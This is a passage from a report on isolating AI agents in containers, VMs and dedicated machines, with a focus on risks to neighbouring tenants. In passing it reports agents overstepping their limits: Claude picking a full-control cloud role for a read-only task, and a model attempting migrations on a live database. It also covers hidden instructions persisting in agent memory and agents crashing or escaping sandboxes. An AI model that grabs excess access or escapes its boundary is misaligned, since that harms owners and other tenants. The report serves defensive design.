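The writer who moved the blog at first thought that giving untrusted code administrator rights must be a mistake, but then changed their mind. The agent needs those rights to install packages, and removing them would do little to protect the laptop, because the VM already does that. This reasoning is sound as long as the agent can't break out of the VM. Because each sandbox has its own engine, sandboxes don't share downloaded container images, and each needs its own copy. The VM was no slower than the host in the writer's test. The same build took 1 minute 29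 seconds in the VM and 1 minute 45 seconds on the host, a difference the writer attributed to ordinary variation between runs.

Anthropic divides rights in a similar way in the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent has full access to its own isolated server, while a proxy outside the server holds the real password for the code repository and checks where the agent is sending its changes. The fact that two companies have reached similar designs is some evidence in the design's favor, though both profit when customers let agents run unattended. In its announcement of a product for running agents this way, Docker (2026) claims that the productivity gains from agents "only come when you let agents run autonomously".

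### Machines that last and machines that don't

Even after giving an agent a whole machine, developers must decide how long the machine should exist. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a container that lasts for one session. The company says this keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do, because nothing it installs or saves there will be available in the next session.

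Mackey (2026) argues in *Code And Let Live* that such short-lived sandboxes are obsolete. Mackey ran Fly.io, a cloud company that had sold short-lived sandboxes for years, and his article launched their replacement, Sprites. A Sprite is a cloud computer with administrator access and 100 GB of lasting storage. It takes a second or two to create and sleeps when idle.

Mackey makes several arguments for lasting machines. An agent on a short-lived machine has to reinstall the project's packages for each job, or its owner has to pay for a system that saves and restores them. Owners who want the agent to work with realistic data have to set up storage outside the sandbox, only because files inside it disappear. Providers also set time limits that suit most jobs (he guesses that 99% finish within 15 minutes) but cut off the long ones. An agent that stays with the application can also see what happens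 after release. For example, the agent in Fly.io's Phoenix.new reads the logs of the application it wrote and investigates when a visitor triggers an error.

The last argument is the strongest for an AI operator, because its job starts where a programmer's often ends. The argument about reinstalling packages is weaker, because a provider can copy a machine that is already set up. Fly.io itself later announced this for Sprites in *Turn And Face The Strange*, as a way to prepare one template and clone it many times. Cloudflare's snapshots can restore an agent's coding session, which also reduces the need to keep one machine running.

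Mackey admits that he is selling something, and his company's stake has grown since. *Turn And Face The Strange* announces that the whole business will focus on "computers for agents", with new investment and a former Docker chief executive in charge. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, welcomed the product and disclosed that Fly.io sponsors some of his work, though it hadn't asked him to write about the product. Fly.io estimates about $4 a month for a quiet website running for 30 hours, but Willison calculated about $655 a month for a machine that uses all its processors and memory around the clock.

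A machine kept between sessions also keeps whatever has gone wrong on it. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction can stay in an agent's memory or working files and take effect again each time the agent starts. Podala Narasimha wants a new sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that several users share in turn can carry contamination from one user to the next. An agent that serves only the publisher avoids contamination between users, but a hidden instruction could still persist on its machine.

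Sprites can save the state of the whole disk in about 300 milliseconds and restore it in about a second. This works well for undoing a bad installation that someone notices quickly, but it is less useful for a live shop. If the publisher restores Tuesday's disk on Thursday, Wednesday's orders disappear unless they are stored elsewhere, and a hidden instruction that arrived on Monday is still there. The weekly rebuild suggested earlier, with the data on a separate disk, would suit the publisher better.

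### Least privilege

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with only the rights the job requires. Giving an agent administrator rights over an entire machine looks like a clear violation of this principle.

How much privilege administrator rights give an agent depends on what is on the machine. A read-only account on a customer database is a larger privilege in practice than full control of an empty VM, because it can expose customers' data. Docker's design limits the agent's power over the host and the owner's passwords, and is permissive only about things the owner can replace. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege allows this if the job needs administrator rights and the boundary holds.

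Podala Narasimha applies a stricter rule, "least agency". An agent should get only the tools, kinds of action and parts of the cluster that its type of task needs, with read-only access where possible. The owner should set these limits for each task rather than once for the whole product. His code sandboxes combine a separate kernel with an unprivileged account and a system disk the agent cannot write to. The agent's main program has no direct connection to the cluster's control plane and can act only through a gateway that checks the details of each request. For example, the gateway might let an agent change how many copies of a service run, but not set the number to zero.

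Part of the apparent conflict with Docker's approach comes from the agents doing different jobs. The Kubernetes paper is about agents that administer other people's running services, where one wrong request can cause an outage. An agent that builds software inside a VM can't cause that kind of outage from there. The publisher's agent has to install a web server, so the strict sandbox would be useless to it.

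Agents also request more access than they need. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode stopped it. An agent that chooses its own permissions will not reliably apply least privilege, so the owner has to set the outer limits.

For important changes, Podala Narasimha prefers that the agent prepare a complete proposal for a person to review and apply. He concedes that such reviews cause delay and can become as tiring as any other approval. They should be less tiring than approving every command if each review covers a whole change. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do look at them.

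### Two tasks

Suppose the publisher first wants to know which kinds of book sold best over three years, and then to move its website and order database from an old server to a new one.

| | Sales analysis | Moving the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | One export to read, one chart to write | System files, software and data throughout the new VM |
| Administrator rights | None | Full rights on the new VM, none on the old server |
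| Network | None | Software sources, certificate authority, old server |
| Passwords | None | One that can read the old database but not change it |
| Lifetime | Minutes | Days for the move, then as long as the site runs |
| Human decisions | Whether the result looks right | When to switch visitors over, and when to delete the old server |

The owner can list everything the analysis needs, so the argument for broad rights doesn't apply here. A restricted container with Python and the usual data packages is enough. Someone should install the packages beforehand and allow plenty of memory, or the agent may fail in the same way as the models in Anthropic's statistics task. The export should leave out customers' names and addresses, which the analysis doesn't need. Without a network connection, the agent has little reason to ask for anything, and the owner can delete the container when the chart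 is finished.

The migration, by contrast, requires the agent to experiment. The old database may not load into the new version, a plug-in may need a library that its makers no longer supply, and file permissions that worked for years may stop the new web server from starting. The agent can do this on the new VM as administrator, without approvals, because no customers use it yet. The owner can save the disk before each large step so that the agent can start again if the step fails.

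The old server needs different treatment because it is still taking orders. Anthropic's log of cases where its models overreached includes an attempt to run migrations against a live database. Giving the agent a read-only password for the old database would prevent that mistake, however confident the agent was. When the new site passes its tests, the publisher can pause orders for a few minutes while the agent copies the last ones. A person can then change the domain's settings to send visitors to the new machine. The old server should stay untouched for a week or two in case something is missing.

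Until the new site takes its first order, the worst the agent can do as administrator is waste a few days of its own work. After that, it can destroy records that exist nowhere else. Before sending any visitors to the new site, the publisher should therefore set up a backup that the agent cannot alter.

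## How other tenants change the choice

So far the publisher has had the most to lose from its own agent. It chose the agent and benefits from the work, and if the agent empties the catalogue, the publisher has to restore the backup. Suppose instead that a hosting company runs the agent on a machine that also holds the law firm's files and the work of 198 other customers. The case for a strong boundary no longer depends on how much risk the publisher will accept:

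1. Tenants on one machine depend on the same components.
2. A failure in one of those components can expose all of them.
3. The tenants who would suffer did not choose the agent and do not profit from it.
4. The provider should therefore treat every agent's code as hostile, and should not count on any agent to behave well.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. If the publisher picks a cheap, weak boundary, it keeps the savings while the law firm and the other tenants bear most of the added risk. The publisher doesn't have to be callous to choose this, because it doesn't pay for its neighbours' expected losses. Podala Narasimha points out that platforms with many tenants already assume programs are hostile, and wants owners to build agent systems on the same assumption.

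### Where the argument is open to attack

A provider can choose to have its tenants share very little. If each has a separate microVM, they share no files, programs or guest kernel, so the objection that they don't depend on the same components is partly right. But they still share the host's kernel and processor, and the agent that Trail of Bits set against Firecracker crashed the host without escaping.

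Many failures expose nobody's data, or only one tenant's. A mistake in the publisher's own proxy, for example, endangers the publisher, but a flaw in a shared kernel can expose every container on the host. A provider should therefore judge each shared component by the worst harm its failure could cause.

The claim that neighbours gain nothing is the weakest premise, because they pay less by sharing a machine, agreed to the provider's terms, and may run agents of their own. But the law firm agreed to share with other customers in general, and it can't inspect what the publisher's agent can do or has been reading. Mutual risk doesn't cancel out either. If all 200 tenants run agents in containers, each endangers the other 199, and a tenant who pays for a stronger boundary protects everyone except itself. No tenant therefore gains by paying alone, even though all of them might prefer that everyone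 paid. The provider can solve this by requiring the stronger boundary for every tenant. The objection does hold among colleagues, so a weaker boundary between payroll and marketing is reasonable if both use an agent that their company chose for them.

Finally, an agent's good behaviour lowers the risk to its neighbours, but a provider can't rely on it to keep tenants apart. Most agents with ordinary jobs probably never attack their boundary, and training has made them harder to trick. But the provider usually can't tell which model a customer runs, what instructions it has, or what it has read recently, and one weak agent on the host may be enough for an attacker. If a persistent attacker had an independent 5% chance of hijacking each of 200 agents, roughly the rate on the benchmark described earlier, they would hijack at least one in more than 99.99% of cases. They would still have to break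 through that agent's boundary, but they would already control something on the host. Anthropic says defences in the model affect what an agent tends to do, while what it is able to do depends on the environment.

### Sharing a kernel

Anthropic runs claude.ai users' code in gVisor containers on its own isolated servers, and nothing runs on the user's computer. The company describes the threat model as more traditional than that of its desktop products, where it has to protect the user's machine from the agent. For claude.ai, it has to protect its own systems from users' code, and users from one another.

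The engineers therefore worked mostly on network settings, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers before launch. A mistake in any of these could connect one user's session to another's, or to Anthropic's internal services, even if gVisor worked perfectly.

The design also doesn't ask users to approve commands, whereas Claude Code originally relied on a user who could read them. Not asking is the right decision for a shared machine, because a person who approves a dangerous command there accepts the risk for people who never saw the request, usually without knowing who they are.

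gVisor gives weaker isolation than a VM, so Anthropic's choice needs some defence. The containers are short-lived, and a new one holds no files from earlier users. Podala Narasimha treats gVisor and small VMs as the two mature options for running code that agents write. An ordinary container, with no second kernel in front of the host's, would be a poor choice for strangers' code.

The isolation OpenClaw recommends depends on the relationship between tenants. Its experimental hosting tool, Fleet, gives each tenant's copy of the system, or cell, its own network, passwords and message accounts. OpenClaw's guide recommends hardened containers for tenants who trust the host and whoever runs it, gVisor or microVMs for riskier work, and separately administered VMs or physical machines for tenants who are hostile or don't trust the same administrator. The separate networks stop cells from contacting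 each other directly, but a cell can still reach the internet unless the host's administrator adds a rule to block it.

### Sharing a processor and memory

Two VMs with separate kernels may still run on the same processor, where one VM's work can slightly change how fast the other runs. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, investigated what an attacker could learn this way on Amazon's cloud. They trusted Amazon and its hypervisor, and assumed the attacker was another customer.

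Ristenpart and colleagues found that, in some scenarios, spending a few dollars gave them a 40% chance of placing a VM on the same physical server as a chosen target. They could confirm when they shared the target's server, and they found signs that they could estimate how busy a neighbour's website was. A competitor of the publisher might pay for that information in the week a big title comes out. On a similar machine in their laboratory, the researchers could also detect when someone in another VM pressed a key, though not directly which key. They called their results on leaked information preliminary.

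Amazon claimed that the techniques would not work in practice, according to Microsoft's *New Type of Cloud Computing Vulnerability?*. Its bulletin of September 17, 2009, which Purdue University reproduces, acknowledges that the research methods could raise an attacker's chance of sharing a server with a particular target. These positions are compatible, since it is easier to share a server with a target than to extract its data. The 40% figure describes a young cloud with two regions, and Amazon has since stopped splitting processor cores between customers, so the figure is not a sound estimate for 2026. But the underlying problem remains, because tenants with separate kernels can still share a processor.

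The researchers considered three remedies. A provider can hide where it places VMs, but this may only slow down a determined attacker. It can try to block every leak, but this works only if it knows them all. Or it can let customers pay for machines that hold nobody else's VMs, which the researchers thought was the only foolproof solution. They calculated that with good planning a customer would never waste more than one machine's capacity. For a company that fills 20 servers, that is at most 5% extra. The publisher needs only a small part of one server but would have to pay for all of it.

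Spying on a neighbour through the processor takes skill and intent, but an agent can use up the machine's resources by accident. An agent stuck in a repair loop can fill the memory or start thousands of processes, which drastically slows the law firm's document search, and the firm can't see why. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker.

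The remedy is also different, since resource limits work in a container as well as in a VM. OpenClaw's Fleet, for example, limits each cell's processes, memory and processor time. A provider worried only about greedy agents would therefore gain little from switching from one to the other. Limits on each tenant can still fail if the provider has sold more capacity than the machine has. Overselling is common because agents are idle much of the time, and it works while they are busy at different times. But when an urgent security update comes out, all 200 agents may start installing packages at once and slow everyone's website, even though each stays within its own limit.

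### Sharing what sessions leave behind

Docker Sandboxes gives every agent its own kernel, and the sandboxes can't contact each other directly over the network. They can still share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. According to Docker's *Share agent skills*, the store stays on the developer's computer after the developer deletes a sandbox. By default, new sandboxes for supported agents can read the store but not change it. The developer can let a sandbox make changes or block its access entirely.

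Suppose the publisher uses one sandbox to read manuscripts that authors submit and another to build the website. If the manuscript agent can write to the store, a hidden instruction in a submission could lead it to alter a skill, which the website agent could then load. Making the store read-only for the website agent wouldn't help, because the manuscript agent could still write to it. Docker says that sandboxes that share the store are in the same trust boundary. To protect the website, the publisher has to restrict the manuscript agent or disconnect the website agent from the store.

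An earlier version of Docker's *Share agent skills* describes the original, looser default, which let any participating sandbox change the shared store. Existing sandboxes keep their old access after a software update, so the developer has to delete and recreate them to get the safer setting. Docker still labels the feature experimental.

These sandboxes normally belong to one developer, so a bad skill harms the person who allowed the sharing. The problem would be more serious if a hosting company gave all its customers one store of agent memories or saved packages. Giving each customer a separate kernel would not stop one customer's agent from leaving something in that store for the next customer's agent. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate memory for each tenant and each agent, with a record of where every entry came from and a way to restore earlier versions. claude.ai avoids much of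 the problem by deleting each session's files, but a server that has to keep a record of last month's repairs needs something closer to Narasimha's design.

### Sharing the agent itself

In OpenClaw, a gateway is the program that receives messages and passes them to agents. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single owner or a team whose members trust each other. The two rival authors from the first section would need two gateways, preferably under different user accounts or on different machines.

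The rule has to be strict because, by default, an agent with tools and no sandbox can list, search and read the conversations of every agent on its gateway, including those with other users. Sandboxing one agent limits what it can look up, but unsandboxed agents can still read its conversations. The gateway uses a conversation's identifier to deliver messages, not to verify who sent them. The owner can narrow these settings and give teammates different roles. But OpenClaw regards the roles as guardrails for cooperating users, and it normally closes vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on one gateway.

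An older version of OpenClaw's guidance covers two cases. In the first, everyone in a company's Slack chat workspace can message the agent. Giving each person a separate memory improves privacy, but everyone still shares the agent's authority. In the second, a company team shares an agent, which OpenClaw considers acceptable if the members trust each other and the agent does only company work. The agent should run on its own machine, VM or container, with its own accounts and nobody's personal logins.

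If the publisher simply told a single agent never to show one author the other's manuscript, the model's judgement would be the only barrier between them. OpenClaw advises against relying on that, because in most failures it sees, someone just messaged the agent and the agent did what they asked. It recommends deciding first who may contact the agent, then where the agent may act, and only then considering the model.

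A shared agent can be more useful than separate ones because it has information about what everyone is doing. For example, an agent that schedules a festival appearance for both authors needs both their calendars. The publisher could run a third agent for that job and give it the calendars but not the manuscripts. The authors would then share only an agent that holds nothing they want to hide from each other.

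### A cloud service that isolates each session

Amazon designed AgentCore Runtime on the assumption that the code it runs may be hostile. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, every user session gets its own microVM with separate computing resources, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory. By default, AWS stops a microVM after 15 minutes without activity or 8 hours in total, though a customer can attach storage that outlasts it. The boundary stays the same whatever the agent does, so the law firm doesn't need to assess the publisher's choice of model.

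AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that AWS checks a session identifier's format but not whether it belongs to the person behind the request. Suppose the publisher offers an agent to its authors through its website, which sends AWS an identifier with each request. If the site doesn't check whose identifier it is either, one author can end up in another's session even though no microVM has failed. The site should therefore choose the identifier itself after each author logs in. For sensitive work, AWS recommends a separate AWS identity for each user or group, so that AWS's own access rules keep them apart.

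Credentials can also connect sessions that the microVMs separate. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in a microVM can obtain the cloud credentials the customer assigned to the agent. If every author's session has credentials for the same manuscript database, the authors share that database, however well AWS isolates their sessions.

AgentCore also has a looser option, Instances, which runs agents on larger VMs in the customer's own account. Each session has its own VM, but several agents can work in one session and share files. AWS says that neither the containers nor the processes the agents run in form a security boundary, so the agents have to trust each other. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS presents Instances as a complement to microVMs. For example, an agent in a microVM might coordinate a project and send long jobs to agents on an instance, where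 they work on the same code, tests and documentation.

The weak separation is reasonable if all the agents on an instance work for one owner, who chose them and gains from their collaboration. If the publisher put the two authors' agents on the same instance, it would again be relying on good behaviour.

### What a breach would cost the neighbours

The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions. A host has 200 tenants, and a breach by one tenant's agent costs each of the other 199 tenants $50,000, or $9.95 million in total. The expected yearly harm to neighbours from one agent is $9.95 million multiplied by the yearly probability of a breach.

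| Assumed or calculated, per agent per year | Container | VM | Dedicated host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed probability of a breach | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None, as there are no neighbours |
| Expected harm to neighbours | $995 | $9.95 | $0 |
| Assumed extra cost over a container | $0 | $60 | $300 |
| Total | $995 | $69.95 | $300 |

VMs have by far the lowest total cost. But the publisher considers only its own bill, which would be $0, $60 or $300, so it chooses the container. This saves it $60 compared with VMs and adds about $985 to other people's expected losses.

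The choice depends largely on the number of neighbours. Each neighbour adds $5 of expected harm if the agent is in a container and 5 cents if it is in a VM. The container is cheaper overall with 12 neighbours or fewer, and the VM is cheaper with 13 or more. If there are no neighbours, the extra $60 for the VM doesn't protect anyone else.

The container's breach probability may be too high. If all 200 tenants ran agents with that probability, each host would have about a 2% chance of a breach every year, and a provider with 1,000 hosts would have about 20 breaches a year. That seems like a lot for agents doing ordinary work. But the VM would still be the better choice unless the container's probability were below about 7 in a million.

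A dedicated host costs $240 more than a VM, so it is the better choice when the VM's expected harm exceeds $240. The break-even breach probability is $240 divided by $9.95 million, or about 2.4 in 100,000, which is roughly 24 times the assumed figure.

More capable agents could close that gap. A breach requires an agent to attack the boundary, for whatever reason, and succeed. If 1 agent in 10,000 tries each year and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the result is the table's 1 in 1,000,000. If a stronger model tries no more often but succeeds in 1 attempt out of 4, the probability rises to 2.5 in 100,000 and the dedicated host becomes cheaper. Such a jump is plausible, given how quickly the hardest container escapes in the Oxford and AISI test went from unsolved to solved. Progress can also reduce the risk, because better training may make attempts rarer and Anthropic expects defenders to harden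 important systems. The provider may not know when to recalculate, since the publisher can switch to a stronger model without telling anyone.

The table also treats breaches as independent. But thousands of hosts may run the same hypervisor, and many of their agents the same model, so one flaw or one hidden instruction could compromise all of them. Suppose a provider has 10,000 such hosts, with 2 million agents in VMs. If breaches are independent, it should expect about two a year, costing about $20 million in total, which it can plan for. A single flaw that exposed every host would cost the 2 million tenants $100 billion. If this happened once in 5,000 years, the yearly average would still be $20 million, but the provider could not cover the $100 billion loss. It might also have seen no breaches for years and concluded that its VMs were perfectly safe. A provider therefore needs to consider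 how much could be lost in its worst year, as well as the yearly average.

The table omits the publisher's own losses because they would not change the ranking. The catalogue is inside the boundary in all three arrangements, so the agent can always delete it, and including that loss would raise every total by the same amount. The publisher also accepted this risk in exchange for the agent's work, which the neighbours never did. Losses that follow from harming the neighbours, such as having to compensate them, are an exception. They depend on the boundary, so they would give the publisher its own reason to spend the $60.

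The assumed price of the dedicated host is probably too low. If 200 tenants each pay $50 a year to share a machine, the whole machine costs $10,000, and a tenant who wants it alone pays $9,950 extra. At that price, the dedicated host beats the VM only if the VM's breach probability is above about 1 in 1,000. A figure of $300 makes more sense for a small physical server, or for a customer with enough agents to fill a large one.

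## What changes on a dedicated machine

Suppose the publisher moves its agent from the hosting company's server to a machine with no other tenants. The law firm and the other 198 customers no longer depend on what the agent does. But the publisher can still lose its catalogue, its orders and anything its passwords open, so these move to the top of the threat model.

The publisher could rent a dedicated VM on shared hardware, rent a dedicated host, or buy a computer and keep it in the office. The table compares these options with the shared server, where every tenant's agent runs in a container on the same kernel.

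| | Shared server | Dedicated VM | Dedicated host | Separate physical computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to protect first | Every tenant's data and service | The owner's files, and the accounts the agent can use | The same as for a dedicated VM | The owner's files and accounts, and other devices on the owner's network |
| From whom | Other tenants and their agents, outsiders, the agent's own errors | Outsiders, the agent's own errors and, less often, strangers on the same hardware | Outsiders and the agent's own errors | Outsiders, the agent's own errors, and anyone who can walk up to the computer |
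| What the owner has to trust | The shared kernel and the host's administrator | The provider, its hypervisor and its control plane | The provider and its control plane | The owner's own maintenance |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the other tenants | Mostly the owner, or the neighbours too if the hypervisor fails | The owner, and people whose data the owner holds | The owner, and people whose data the owner holds |

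Most threats are the same in all four columns. Strangers send requests to the publisher's website wherever it runs, and the agent can misread an error message on any hardware. A dedicated machine removes only the neighbours, as possible attackers and possible victims.

Owning a machine shifts trust away from the provider more than renting a dedicated host does, because the host's customer still relies on the provider to run the control plane and clean up after the previous customer. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* advises providers to wipe the memory, erase the local disks and return the firmware (the software built into each device) to a known good state between tenants. An office computer needs no provider, so the publisher has to do this kind of work itself. Of these options, the office computer is the most isolated from strangers' programs, but unless the publisher gives it a separate network,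 it is likely to share one with the firm's accounts and everyone's laptops, which a rented VM normally can't reach.

Most of the loss now falls on the party that chose the agent, so the neighbours' expected losses are too small to justify spending much on a stronger boundary. The publisher would do better to spend the money on backups and on passwords that grant narrower access. Some externality remains, because the order database holds the names and addresses of customers who didn't choose the agent either.

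### One virtual machine for each employee

NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated in June 2026, is a plan for giving employees agents that can run around the clock. Each employee gets a VM and connects to it from their own computer, and the agent works only inside the VM.

NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* explains why the company considers containers insufficient for agents. Even an agent that only summarises email or drafts support tickets does so by writing and running code, which NVIDIA considers too risky on a shared kernel. A model that only answers requests can stay in a container. Several employees' VMs can share a node (one physical machine in a cluster), and NVIDIA reserves dedicated hosts for stricter cases.

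In *Workload Isolation*, NVIDIA calls putting different tenants' VMs on one node "inherently less secure" and recommends one tenant per node where possible. The workspace design is consistent with this advice if the tenant is the company, because its employees have separate operating systems on hardware that only their employer uses. A hosting company that copied the design for 200 strangers would be sharing nodes between tenants, which is NVIDIA's second choice.

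An agent with a VM to itself still isn't the VM's administrator. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* lets the agent write only to its home folder. A proxy keeps real passwords from the agent, as in Anthropic's strict container. The agent can contact only addresses that the company has approved, and neither the agent nor the employee can add one during a task. Only the people who run the host can create the agent's sandbox, upgrade it or change its rules.

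The publisher's agent couldn't install a web server under these rules, and NVIDIA says the design isn't for serving applications to other people anyway. The publisher could still borrow its method of planning for failure. In NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, the company asks which protections would remain as an attacker gained more control:

- If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, the network limits still apply, a person still reviews changes to important company records, and the logs still show what happened.
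- If an attacker becomes root inside the VM, the company can still detect unusual traffic from outside, cancel the employee's login, stop the VM and rebuild it from a clean image (a template with the approved software already installed). In the more advanced version of the design, the program that holds the passwords can also run where root in the VM can't read them.
- If the hypervisor or control plane fails, NVIDIA leaves the response to whoever provides it.

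A company that rents its VMs therefore can't complete its threat model alone. It has to ask the provider how it would learn of a hypervisor failure and what the provider would do about it.

NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* shows how to build the design on Red Hat's server software. Each VM keeps its files between sessions, but finished work goes to the employer's central systems, so a user should lose little if their VM is rebuilt. The implementation also stores workspaces on a shared network drive, where the hypervisor doesn't separate files, so the drive's permissions have to keep one employee's agent out of another's folder.

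### A virtual machine on the owner's laptop

Claude Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's everyday computer. In Anthropic's original design, the VM could access only a folder that the user chose and one that held Claude's settings. Passwords stayed in the laptop's password store. Users can now let Claude only read a folder, read and write in it, or read and write without deleting anything. The last option is useful for people who worry about losing files, though the agent could presumably still overwrite a file with a worse version.

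At first, Anthropic also ran Cowork's agent loop inside the VM. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can let a command run unsandboxed. Cowork had no such program, so nothing could exempt a command from the VM's containment.

The practical weakness of this arrangement was that if the VM failed to start, the user had no agent, not even to help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the laptop and left code execution in the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Claude can now keep using its file and web tools while the VM is down, but commands fail until the VM recovers.

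Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the VM still limits the files and networks that the agent's code can reach. That is true of the code, but the loop also reads and writes files in the connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plug-ins. All of this now happens on the laptop itself, where a permission system in Anthropic's application decides what to allow. In Anthropic's own experience, custom components fail before hypervisors do, so the move probably weakened security more than the company suggests. It may still have been worthwhile, since people who find a sandbox unreliable tend to look for a way to do without it. NVIDIA keeps the loop inside the VM and treats running it outside as a separate design that it may add later.

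Cowork has since moved again, from a local VM to Anthropic's servers. According to Clubic's *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, new tasks on Pro and Max subscriptions have run there since 6 October 2026, while business customers could still choose where theirs ran for the time being. An Anthropic staff member quoted in Willison (2026), *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, explains that users disliked the local VM's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop.

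In the cloud version of Claude Cowork, each session has its own temporary sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the sandbox can't reach private network addresses and that the access tokens inside it expire within hours. Claude can open files on the user's laptop only through the desktop application, and only in folders the user has connected.

After the move, the agent's code no longer runs on the laptop, so a fault in the local hypervisor matters much less. But the user now shares infrastructure with Anthropic's other customers and relies on Anthropic to keep customers separate. Clubic adds that when a task needs a local file, a copy goes to Anthropic's servers and stays there until the user deletes the session. For the publisher, that file could be an unpublished manuscript, and the contract with the author may not allow a copy on another company's servers.

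### A machine that the owner can erase

In February 2026, Microsoft published advice for organisations that wanted to try OpenClaw. Its security researchers described the software as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and said it did not belong on an ordinary personal or work computer. They thought that most organisations might do best not to use it at all. Those that went ahead should take these precautions:

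1. Run it on a dedicated VM or a separate physical computer that nobody uses for daily work.
2. Give it accounts of its own, without special privileges.
3. Let it see only data that isn't sensitive.
4. Monitor it continuously, including the instructions it saves for itself.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely.

Only the first precaution concerns the machine. Microsoft divides an agent's environment into identity (the accounts it can use), execution (the tools it can run) and persistence (the changes it can keep from one run to the next). A separate machine deals mainly with execution. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use its accounts through normal connections, and a changed schedule or saved instruction can restore the attacker's influence the next day.

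Microsoft therefore treats rebuilding as routine maintenance. An owner can back up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which saves the agent's working state but not its passwords. Backing up the parent folder saves the passwords too, which makes restoring easier but also makes the backup a target for theft.

Like a saved disk, either kind of backup can preserve a hidden instruction. If the publisher checks the agent's saved instructions only once a month, it may have to restore a backup that is weeks old and redo the work done since then. How often it should check depends on how much of the agent's work it could stand to lose.

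The limit on sensitive data is the hardest precaution to follow. An agent that can't see customers' names and addresses can't look after the order database, so the publisher would have to ignore part of the advice or give the agent a smaller job. Microsoft was writing for people evaluating OpenClaw, and the limit is sensible for them. Microsoft also sells most of the monitoring tools it recommends, though an owner can follow all five precautions without them.

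### When a machine really has one tenant

A personal laptop is a single-tenant machine in the sense that it has one owner and usually one account, but it may hold tax returns, family photographs, an employer's contracts and a manuscript that an author sent in confidence. An agent that tidies up invoices needs only one folder. The other files are in effect a second tenant's data. They don't benefit from the agent's work, but a great deal could be lost if the agent leaked or deleted them, and some of them belong to other people.

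Connected folders protect the owner from only some of the agent's tools. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork's internals, called the VM a strong boundary but pointed out that the Chrome integration works outside it, in the browser where the user is already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a separate browser that keeps the owner's tabs and logins away from the agent. Claude can also operate other programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels* says that Claude can use an approved program to reach files outside the connected folders, and that marking a folder read-only gives no equivalent protection. An owner who connects one folder and then approves a word processor may have let the agent edit every document on the laptop.

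Windows can give the agent its own account on the same computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a separate session in which the agent can't use the owner's desktop, clipboard or keyboard, and the logs show whether the person or the agent took an action. The announcement also says that OpenClaw can now run on Windows inside Microsoft's containment software. Four months earlier, Microsoft had advised against running OpenClaw on a normal workstation, but the two positions are compatible because that advice applied only to OpenClaw "in its current form". The containment software was still an early preview, so an owner with valuable files on the laptop has good reason to prefer the older advice for now.

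**A spare computer logged in to the owner's main accounts** has the opposite problem. The disk holds nothing important, but the agent shares the owner's accounts, so it can read the same email and change the same cloud folders as it could on the laptop. Erasing the computer won't bring back a deleted cloud folder or recall a message to an author. An email account is particularly dangerous to share because many other services send password resets there.

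A better arrangement is to give the agent its own email address, forward what it needs, and share a read-only calendar with it. This makes the agent a worse personal assistant, since it can't search ten years of mail for an old contract. As a compromise, Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which can be revoked without revoking the user's. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers safeguards for another of Anthropic's agents, including user approvals, checks on sensitive data and password handling. An owner needs such controls on a separate computer as much as on a laptop, because data can also leave through the services an agent is allowed to use.

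When a company runs agents for two departments on one VM, the cloud provider sees a single customer. But if payroll wants to keep salaries from marketing, the VM has two tenants. The weaker boundary that suits colleagues works only while neither agent has root on the VM. If marketing's agent has root so that it can install design software, the company can revoke that access or rent a second VM, which is usually less trouble.

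NVIDIA gives each person a VM for much the same reason, but its *Deployment Tiers* also includes a shared server for teams that need larger models or common data. For that server, it calls for stronger controls on tenancy and data, and for wiping GPU memory and local disks between users.

**A dedicated VM on shared hardware** still shares the physical host with other tenants. A provider that advertises it simply as "single-tenant" leaves out the host, which is the one layer the customer can't inspect. This is still probably the right arrangement for the publisher, because its own agent is much more likely to damage the catalogue by mistake than a stranger is to break through a well-maintained hypervisor. A dedicated host wouldn't protect against the agent's mistakes.

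The answer could be different for a bank, or for a laboratory that instructs agents to carry out attacks. NVIDIA says that a dedicated machine provides the best isolation but costs the most, and that VMs suit most needs. A customer that worries more about the provider than about other customers could also use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a VM's contents from the host, though the VM would still stop if another customer crashed the host.

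### What separate machines cost

Idle machines take up more memory as their number grows. Suppose a company gives each of 100 employees a VM with 8 GB of memory. If all the VMs stay on, they take up 800 GB. If the company stops idle VMs and no more than 30 employees use theirs at once, it needs 240 GB.

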